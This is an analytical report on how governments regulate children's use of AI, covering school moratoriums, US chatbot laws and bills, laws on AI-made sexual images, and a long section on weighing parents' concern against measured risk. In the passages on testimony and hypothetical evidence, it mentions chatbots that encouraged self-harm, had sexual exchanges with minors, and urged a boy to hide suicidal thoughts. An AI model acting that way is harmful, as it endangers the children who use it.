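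The ban on companion chatbots addresses emotional dependence, and the city gave no separate evidence for it. Samuels also objected to classroom technology when parents and teachers don't understand what information it collects. Under the new policy, the city said it would switch off the AI in more than 38 programs, or drop any program where that was impossible.

### Los Angeles

On the same day, parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens went to a school board committee meeting in Los Angeles to demand a moratorium on AI and learned that the district already had one, which also surprised board members. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's unanimous June vote to limit screen time.

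The moratorium bars an estimated 378,000 students in all grades from using generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). Previously, students aged 13 or older could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use. The district told reporters that the restrictions would last while it reviewed instructional use and safeguards (K-12 Dive, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*, 2026). Its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, called AI "an emerging technology" and said the aim was to keep teaching and learning central. The officials gave reasons related to learning and cited no data on harm.

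Parents' influence in Los Angeles was indirect. Schools Beyond Screens had campaigned for the screen-time limits, and administrators relied on those limits when they blocked AI. But the June policy set no rules on AI, and the officials didn't mention parents' views when they explained the moratorium. Klein (2026) says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that both cities' policies grew out of parents' concern about educational technology. That seems right for Los Angeles if "concern" means concern about screens in general.

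### Elections and ballot measures

In Chicago, campaigners took the issue to school board candidates, who signed a pledge in September 2026 demanding a three-year moratorium on generative AI in schools (Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026)). The pledge commits candidates before they have seen any evidence from New York or Los Angeles, which is part of its appeal to campaigners but also its main drawback.

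A ballot measure can also put pressure on companies before anyone votes on it. Common Sense Media supported a California bill that would have kept companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it could unintentionally ban minors from using such tools altogether. Common Sense Media then turned to voters, filing a proposed ballot measure on AI and children in October 2025. OpenAI filed a rival measure in December, and in January 2026 the two organisations agreed to back a single text.

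### Bereaved parents and companion chatbots

Newsom did sign a narrower bill, Senate Bill 243, on the same day in October 2025. Its author was Steve Padilla, the state senator who later proposed a moratorium on companion products for children. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI's maker after her son's death, campaigned for it. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break, and the company must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Families can sue over violations.

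The law mainly addresses self-harm and, to a lesser extent, emotional dependence. Its supporters relied on accounts of individual deaths because there was no count of cases. From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, though a referral doesn't show whether the chatbot did any harm.

New York State's similar law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users of any age that they are not talking to a human. Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting AI from providing therapy. The Illinois law coincides with the views of most parents in the *JAMA Pediatrics* survey, but that survey took place three months after the governor signed the law. Social workers had backed the bill.

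Bereaved parents had an even more visible role in Congress. In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine, the father of Adam Raine, testified at a Senate hearing chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. The next month Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot user to verify their age. It would also allow criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offence for companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit exchanges with minors (K-12 Dive).

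The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. Senator Josh Hawley shared testimonials from families in the room before saying "This has got to stop," according to Medill (2026), a news service run by Northwestern University's journalism school. Hawley's office wrote in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the parents' children had died or hurt themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots". No court has established that in the case of Garcia's son or Raine's son. The testimony is good evidence of what some chatbots wrote to some children, but it can't show how many children a ban would protect or how many would lose something they found helpful.

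Families' stories also affect state laws, though companies have their own influence. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots at 13. It says technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, argues that bans and age checks are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. Ambrose prefers better parental controls and rules aimed at documented harms.

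### The KIDS Act

Supporters and opponents of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, H.R. 7757, both say they speak for parents. The bill covers social media, games and data as well as AI. Under its chatbot section, companies would have to disclose that a chatbot is AI and suggest a pause to any child who had been chatting for three hours without stopping. Their chatbots could not claim to be doctors or therapists (Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026)).

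A committee of the House of Representatives approved the first version of the KIDS Act in March 2026 on a party-line vote. The same day, the National Parents Union published a poll showing that large majorities of parents wanted chatbot laws, and used it to argue against the bill. The parents had answered questions about safeguards such as warnings and alerts, not about the group's legal objections to the bill. In June, a compromise between the bill's Republican sponsor, Brett Guthrie, and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, met several of those objections. The comparison below draws on the National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

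| Objection to the March version | The bill that the House passed |
|---|---|
| It would override stronger state laws | States may give minors greater protection, and the bill overrides only laws that conflict with it |
| Companies would be responsible only if they knew a user was a minor or deliberately avoided finding out | The chatbot rules also apply if a company "should have known" |
| Parents would lose the right to sue | The bill expressly preserves state injury and product liability law |
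| Companies would have no "duty of care", a legal duty to design products with children's safety in mind | Still no duty of care |

The National Parents Union was not solely responsible for the changes, because Democrats had pressed for some of them too. The group also objected that companies could avoid the rules by calling a chatbot "incidental" to their main service, which would matter for assistants built into social media apps.

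The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Rep. Brett Guthrie called it a milestone rather than a finish line, and Pallone said it set minimum standards that states could build on (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). A one-page summary from Guthrie's office, *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, says the bill would give parents easy-to-use controls and children access to mental health resources, but gives no figures on how common any of the harms it addresses are. Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, says in *Vote No on the KIDS Act* that the bill's break reminder is weaker than limits some social media companies have adopted voluntarily, and that parents were shut out of the drafting.

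A bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general also warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package* (2026). The Congressional Research Service sees less risk of this, but courts would have to decide which state laws conflict with the federal one.

On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four bills: the Kids Online Safety Act and bills on chatbots, AI toys and young people's privacy (Captain Compliance's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances KOSA and Children’s AI Safety Bills*, 2026). The chatbot bill, the CHATBOT Act, is the closest to what parents told the National Parents Union they wanted. It would require parental consent before a minor opens an account, and family accounts that let parents oversee their children's activity (Tech Policy Press' *Senate Committee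 Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said the bill would put parents in charge of how their children use chatbots.

In October, lawmakers still had not agreed on the competing online safety bills, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

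### Fake nude images

One mother's complaint led to a federal law. In 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Her mother, Anna McAdams, spent months trying to have them removed, but they came down only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz then sponsored the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

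The Berry family's experience explains the law better than polls do, since pollsters have hardly asked parents about this harm. States had also been changing their criminal laws, and by August 2025, 45 had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to the American campaign group Enough Abuse.

Britain relied more on data. In February 2025 the government announced a new offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. It cited the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts had found 3,512 AI-made abuse images on a single dark web site in 30 days.

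### Regulators

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain, for a study, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. In its announcement, the commission focused on emotional dependence and warned that children may come to trust chatbots that act like friends. One commissioner, Mark Meador, also mentioned in a statement reports that chatbots had amplified suicidal thoughts. The companies hold data that parents and academics can't see, so the inquiry could measure harm better than another poll.

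The commission had already strengthened its rule on children's data after a review that began in 2019, years before pollsters asked parents about chatbots. Companies now need a parent's separate consent before they share the data of a child under 13 with others for training AI.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The codes require companion chatbots to keep children out of conversations that are sexual or encourage self-harm. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, had cited reports from school nurses that 10- and 11-year-olds were spending up to five or six hours a day with AI companions. Nurses may learn of chatbot use that parents don't know about, but they mostly see children with problems, so their reports are weak evidence of how common heavy use is.

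### Have the rules changed what children do?

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these rules changed children's use of AI or reduced harm. American surveys of teenagers offer little support for school bans. Pupils at schools with a ban used AI for schoolwork as much as pupils at other schools did, and most of those who found a tool blocked switched to a personal device.

In 2025, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools with strict phone rules used their phones less during school hours than pupils at the other schools, but there was no clear difference in total phone use or mental wellbeing. Because schools choose their own phone rules, the study can't prove that the rules had no effect.

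The Los Angeles moratorium has a similar gap. District software blocks AI on district devices, and on a pupil's own device if the pupil is signed in to a school account. A pupil who signs out on their own device can use ChatGPT.

New York has promised that a coalition including pupils, parents and teachers will report on its moratorium and pilots. Researchers could use the cutoff between grades 8 and 9 to compare how much pupils' work changes on each side. But pupils also get a new school and new teachers in grade 9, so researchers would need results from earlier years to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of AI.

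California's law, New York State's law and the KIDS Act all include the three-hour reminder, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes children stop. Companies could test this within weeks by randomly varying the interval.

### Which harms have drawn the most rules?

Sexual images have drawn the most laws, counting each state separately. The newer laws and bills on chatbots focus mainly on self-harm and emotional dependence. The last column of the table below rates the evidence that AI causes each harm.

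| Harm | Rules adopted or announced | Federal bills in the US | Do parents name it? | Evidence that AI is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation with AI-made images | Take It Down Act, 45 states' criminal laws, British offence for AI tools | None of those above focuses on it | Pollsters have hardly asked | Strong for images that AI made |
| Self-harm and other mental-health harm | California, New York State, Illinois, Australia | GUARD Act, KIDS Act | Most reject emotional support and AI therapy, but few polls ask about self-harm | Weak |
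| Emotional dependence | California, New York State, New York City's ban on companion chatbots | GUARD Act, KIDS Act, CHATBOT Act | Most reject chatbots for emotional support | Weak |
| Weaker learning | New York City, Los Angeles | None | Cheating tops school worries, and learning ranks lower | Strong for an unrestricted chatbot, in one experiment |
| Misuse of children's data | Federal Trade Commission's rule on children's data, New York City's review of school software | KIDS Act, Youth AI Privacy Act | Large majorities worry, but few put it first | Moderate |

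Laws on AI-made sexual images address the risk with the strongest evidence, and polls had little influence on them. Legislators could extend existing crimes to cover these images, which is easier than regulating a new product. The chatbot laws match parents' dislike of artificial friends and therapists, and their sponsors relied on a few terrible cases. Research on dread would also predict this response.

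Only local rules address the risk that AI weakens children's learning, partly because school boards control classrooms. But much of the unsupervised chatbot use, which the Turkish trial resembles, happens at home, where New York's rules don't apply and Los Angeles's cover only district devices and school accounts.

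## How much weight should regulators give to parents' concern?

Some scholars would say that legislators waste limited time and money when they prioritize the risks of companion chatbots over AI's harm to learning, for which there is stronger evidence. Others would reply that counts of harm leave out much of what parents rightly care about. Scholars had the same argument earlier about pollution and nuclear power.

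### The case for following estimated harm

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court a year later, argued that public alarm, congressional politics and scientific uncertainty lead regulators to make bad decisions. He said they spend huge sums removing the last traces of one hazard, choose which hazards to tackle almost at random, and value a life very differently from one rule to the next. He also argued that some rules do more damage than the hazard. According to the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s review of the book, sewage rules meant to save one life every five years would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year because they encouraged burning waste. Breyer wanted an independent and prestigious new agency to set consistent priorities.

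The moral argument for this approach is that a child whose injury nobody reports matters as much as one whose parents testify in Congress. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill this year, it should choose the one that prevents the most harm, whichever children that helps.

Public concern can also be misplaced even when everyone involved is behaving sensibly. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a cascade in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. Some repeat it because they know little about the subject and assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can start a cascade deliberately.

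Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local mother, read frightening newspaper stories about the dump and began going door to door. Officials moved hundreds of families out, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites across the country, for which it had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the site ever posed a significant risk. That was probably too dismissive, since a study of former residents published in 2011 found more premature births than expected.

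The inflated early figures for AI-made abuse images spread in a similar way, though reports linked to AI were rising fast. Cascades can spread true alarms as well as false ones, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Spotting a cascade is therefore a reason to check the facts, but it doesn't show that parents are wrong.

### The case for values that counts leave out

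Paul Slovic, who helped found the psychometric paradigm with Baruch Fischhoff, accepted in his 1987 review that lay people sometimes lack information, but argued that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns. A count of deaths treats all deaths alike, but people may also care whether the victims agreed to the risk and whether those who profit from an activity also bear its risks.

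This argument is especially strong for children. A girl whose classmate uses AI to make a nude image of her accepted no risk and gained nothing, while a 17-year-old who lets a chatbot write an essay had some choice and saved an evening's work. Younger children can't meaningfully agree to a risk. Counting injuries also misses wrongs that injure nobody, such as a toy company keeping recordings from a child's bedroom.

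Kuran and Sunstein reply that seemingly richer reasoning often rests on misinformation, and that regulators have to check in each case whether it does. They still think public values should count. Even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, they say, a government need not put bicycles first, as long as the public's reasons for putting power plants first survive scrutiny and rest on accurate facts.

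The two sides disagree more deeply about who should settle moral questions. Sunstein later argued for close attention to costs and benefits in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that such expert analysis hides the role risk regulation plays in endorsing one contested view of how to live. They conceded that hiding this role may spare the law some divisive fights. With AI companions, the contested view is that comfort should come from people, and a trial showing that lonely users feel better can't refute it.

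### The case for answering to parents

One argument for giving parents' concern a lot of weight is that parents are legally responsible for their children, know them better than any official does, and live with the results if something goes wrong. On this view, a regulator needs a very good reason to override them, and a democratic government may properly spend money on what voters fear. *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says that counsel for a US House committee told environmental experts at a 1990 symposium that Congress must respond to how serious the public thinks a problem is. An agency that ignored parents might soon lose its powers. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concludes that most proposals to make regulation more rational conflict strongly with responding to the public in this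 way.

The argument's weakness is that a duty to care for one's own child gives no authority over other people's children. A father who dislikes AI companions can forbid them at home, but he needs a further argument to forbid them to his neighbours' children. The competition between families that Bursztyn and colleagues describe may justify school rules, but it seems less relevant to AI companions, since few parents would buy their child an AI friend just to keep up with classmates.

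Children's interests can also conflict with their parents'. A law that let parents read every chat could expose a child who asked a chatbot what to do about being hit at home. Governments should therefore give parents' views more weight on rules that help them supervise, such as optional controls, than on rules that bind every family or end a child's privacy completely.

### How the EPA ranked 31 problems

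The best-known attempt to compare expert and public priorities is *Unfinished Business* (1987), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, had asked staff to compare the risks from all the major environmental problems. About 75 managers and experts spent nine months on 31 problems, according to *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) by Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis.

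Four groups each ranked the problems by a different kind of damage: cancer, other illness, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility. Nobody combined the four rankings, which would have meant deciding how many cancer cases are as bad as a dead lake. The staff did not consider how voluntary, familiar or fair each risk was, what it would cost to reduce, or what the public wanted.

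They had hoped to rely on data but often had to rely on judgement. For example, they had reasonably good information on about 30 of the hundreds or even thousands of possible hazardous air pollutants. Those 30 might have accounted for only a small part of the total risk, or for most of it if the agency had studied the worst ones first.

The table compares the staff's rankings with the public's, which came from Roper Organization polls between 1984 and 1986. Each number is the public's ranking of that problem among 15.

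| Problem | EPA staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and hazardous waste | Medium to low | High (1st) |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High (3rd) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High | High (4th) |
| Pesticides in food | High | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low (15th) |

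Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, tried to explain the gap in *EPA Journal* (1987). He wrote that indoor air pollution was undramatic, came from familiar sources that people found useful, and left nobody obvious to blame, while hazardous waste was intrusive and involuntary and had a clear culprit. Hazardous waste could be very dangerous to people who lived beside it, but few people lived that close. In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, while 16% thought there was any close enough to threaten their own health.

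In Allen's account, weaker learning resembles indoor air pollution, while suicides linked to chatbots are more like hazardous waste. The comparison suggests where regulators should look for neglected harms, but it doesn't prove that parents rank AI harms in the wrong order.

### What followed, and what critics said

The EPA's spending matched public opinion better than it matched the staff's risk rankings. Morgenstern warned that this wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the agency's own hard work had kept some risks low, such as industrial water pollution. He still suspected that money would do more good on neglected problems such as indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses.

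In 1990 a committee of 39 scientists and other experts reviewed the work for the EPA Science Advisory Board and reached much the same conclusion about priorities, though it declined to rank risks to human health. GAO then urged EPA to work with Congress to shift resources towards the larger risks, and to teach the public about relative risk. Changing the budget was hard because Congress had written a dozen or so environmental laws, many with their own goals and deadlines. Supporters of mandatory cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules later used the 1987 report to argue their case.

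One of Hammitt's criticisms in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* is that risk rankings depend on how analysts divide up the problems. Air pollution might rank high as a whole, but some of its parts would rank low if analysts listed them separately. The same problem applies to AI. "Mental-health harm from chatbots" combines deaths with mild distress, and would probably rank higher than either alone if a regulator simply added up the damage.

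Hammitt also argues that regulators should rank possible remedies instead of risks. The next million dollars may be better spent on a modest risk with a cheap remedy than on a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Ranking remedies takes far more information, though, because it requires an estimate of how well each would work, and nobody has such estimates for most AI rules.

Later projects tried to include the public values that had been left out. States, cities, Native American tribes and EPA's regional offices carried out their own rankings, and many included members of the public, industry and environmental groups. Hammitt sees this as recognition that risk experts have little special knowledge of what people value.

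### What concern can and cannot settle

Much of the dispute is easier to resolve when regulators split a decision into parts, because parents' views are good evidence on some questions and almost useless on others.

| Question | Can parents' concern help to answer it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes matter? | Yes | Losing trust within a family may matter even if no child is injured |
| Which trade-offs are acceptable? | Yes | Parents may accept less privacy for teenagers in exchange for self-harm alerts |
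| What should researchers investigate first? | Partly | Worry about AI toys can justify testing them |
| Will families accept a rule? | Yes | Parents who think a ban is silly may help a child to get round it |
| How common is a harm? | No | Many parents don't know whether their child uses chatbots |
| Does AI cause the harm? | No | Distressed teenagers seek out chatbots, so use and distress go together anyway |
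| Does a rule work? | No | A popular break reminder may not make anyone stop |

Parents can still provide direct evidence of harm. If a mother finds that a chatbot encouraged her son to hide his suicidal thoughts, a regulator should read the messages. A poll in which 80% of parents say they worry about such messages is weaker evidence, because most of those parents have never seen one.

Parents' concern is also an incomplete guide to what researchers should study. The public ranked global warming last in the 1980s, so a research budget based only on public concern would have neglected it. Regulators could reserve part of their budget for harms that specialists rank high and parents rank low.

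### An invented example

Suppose that each year, in one state, classmates make fake nude images of 200 teenagers, and chatbots noticeably weaken the writing of 20,000. In a poll, 70% of parents are very worried about the images and 35% are very worried about the effect on writing. All these numbers are invented.

To compare the two harms, a regulator must decide how many cases of weaker writing are as bad as one fake image. The poll doesn't provide that number, because it measured how many parents worry, not how bad they think each harm is.

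Suppose also that the state can afford only one of two equally expensive rules. An image law would prevent 50 of the 200 image cases, and a school rule would prevent 1,000 of the 20,000 writing cases. The table expresses all harm as an equivalent number of weaker-writing cases.

| Weight of one image case | Total harm from images | Total harm from weaker writing | Harm the image law prevents | Harm the school rule prevents |
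|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Weaker writing is the larger harm unless one image counts for more than 100 writing cases (20,000 ÷ 200). But the image law is the better rule if an image counts for more than 20 writing cases (1,000 ÷ 50). If an image counts for 50, the state should therefore pass the image law, even though weaker writing does twice as much damage overall. This is Hammitt's point about ranking remedies.

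The weight in the first column is a moral judgement, and parents have as much right as anyone to help choose it. They have no special knowledge of the other numbers. If there could be anywhere from 50 to 2,000 image victims, the weight at which images become the larger harm could be anywhere from 400 (for 50 victims) to 10 (for 2,000). In that case, a better count of victims might do more to settle the argument than another poll.

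### Acting before the data exist

Nobody can yet fill in a table like that for real AI harms, so people who want rules now often appeal to the precautionary principle. This is the idea that regulators should guard against a possible harm even when its cause is uncertain. Sunstein calls it incoherent in *Laws of Fear* because precautions create dangers too. Banning AI companions might protect one child from becoming dependent on them but take away some comfort from another who has nobody else to talk to. Sunstein adds in *Precautions against What?* (2005) that the principle often seems to give clear guidance only because one of the risks comes to mind more easily.

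Sunstein would keep a narrow precautionary principle for potential catastrophes, which probably wouldn't cover individual deaths. For everything else, Sunstein recommends weighing costs and benefits, and steering people without removing their choices. A regulator could, for example, require chatbots to alert parents to signs of self-harm unless the family turns the alerts off.

Waiting for data can also harm children, since a child may be most of the way through adolescence before a five-year study ends. One critical review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* also points out that the public might be right when a risk is truly uncertain. Regulators should need less evidence when the possible harm is more serious and permanent, and when a rule places less of a burden on the families it affects. Requiring a companion app to refer suicidal users to a crisis line easily meets this standard. Making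 every adult prove their age to use any chatbot needs better evidence, because it affects far more people and collects sensitive data about them.

A rule can also help produce the missing evidence if it is temporary and covers only some grades, like New York City's moratorium. A permanent ban that covered everyone on the same day would leave little to compare.

### When a protective rule backfires

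Airlines in the United States let children under two fly free on a parent's lap. In 1997 a White House commission recommended that small children sit in safety seats during take-off, landing and turbulence. The recommendation seems obviously right, and the Federal Aviation Administration began to consider a rule the next year.

A rule requiring child safety seats on planes would have made many families buy an extra ticket, and some would have driven instead, which is more dangerous. The seats would have prevented an estimated 0.4 child deaths in air crashes a year, according to the University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003). If even 5% to 10% of the families had switched to driving, the extra road deaths would probably have outnumbered the lives saved, according to UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more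 deaths than it prevents* (2003). The FAA withdrew the proposal in 2005 (*Child Restraint Systems*, 2005). It later estimated that a mandatory rule would have added 72 transport deaths over ten years (FAA, 2011), although it still advises parents to use the seats.

A chatbot ban could backfire in the same way if children moved to something worse, as pupils may when they use their own devices to get round a school's block. A teenager shut out of the large companies' chatbots might find a foreign companion app with no crisis procedure. The FAA knew the death rates for cars and planes but still had to guess how many families would drive. With chatbots, nobody knows either how many children would switch or how much more dangerous the alternatives are. This risk is a reason to monitor a ban closely, but it doesn't prove that a ban would fail.

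Misdirected rules also use up time and money. A school district that spends its training budget on detecting AI companions has less to spend on teaching pupils to write without a chatbot.

### Better ways to ask parents

Officials can learn who is angry from petitions, public meetings and full inboxes, but these discourage disagreement. A father who thinks an AI tutor helped his son may not say so in a room full of worried parents. Kuran and Sunstein therefore recommend that officials pay particular attention to anonymous polls. These protect parents who hold unpopular opinions, though they don't give parents better information.

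Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed, tries to do both. Organisers recruit a sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them question experts and talk to each other for several days, and then poll them anonymously. Kuran and Sunstein warn that people may still hide their real opinions in the discussions, which would distort what participants learn from each other. Also polling them anonymously during the event, and showing everyone the results, would reduce that problem.

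Fischhoff and colleagues developed a more structured method and tested it on an invented middle school. Experts defined 22 risks to pupils' health and safety and described each on a standard summary sheet, then participants ranked them. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, by Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), 218 risk managers ranked the risks both as wholes and through separate judgements about the risks' various qualities. The two rankings agreed reasonably well, both for individuals and for groups, which suggests that participants had fairly stable views. But risk managers are used to this kind of exercise, and parents might find it harder.

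The method would suit AI well. Each sheet could give the estimated number of children affected, with its range, how bad a typical case is, whether children can avoid the risk, and what researchers don't know. Parents would then rank the same five harms using the same facts. Experts would still choose the categories, so the organisers should test whether splitting a harm in two changes the order.

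Trade-off questions are cheaper and can go into an ordinary survey. A pollster could ask parents to choose between two programmes that cost the same, one that prevents 10 fake nude images and one that stops chatbots from weakening 500 pupils' writing. Randomly varying the 500 across respondents would show roughly where parents switch from one programme to the other, which is the weight missing from the invented example. Some parents will refuse to make the trade, and people often respond too little to how large a number is, so the survey would give a range for the weight.

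Parents also shouldn't be the only people asked how severe a harm is. Hammitt notes that people who live with a disease often rate it as less bad than healthy people do, perhaps because healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt. Teenagers who have been the target of a fake image could judge its severity from experience, and might rate it lower or higher than parents expect. Fischhoff and Willis note in *Adolescent Vulnerability* that adults hold summits and conferences about the dangers facing teenagers, but only some include any teenagers.
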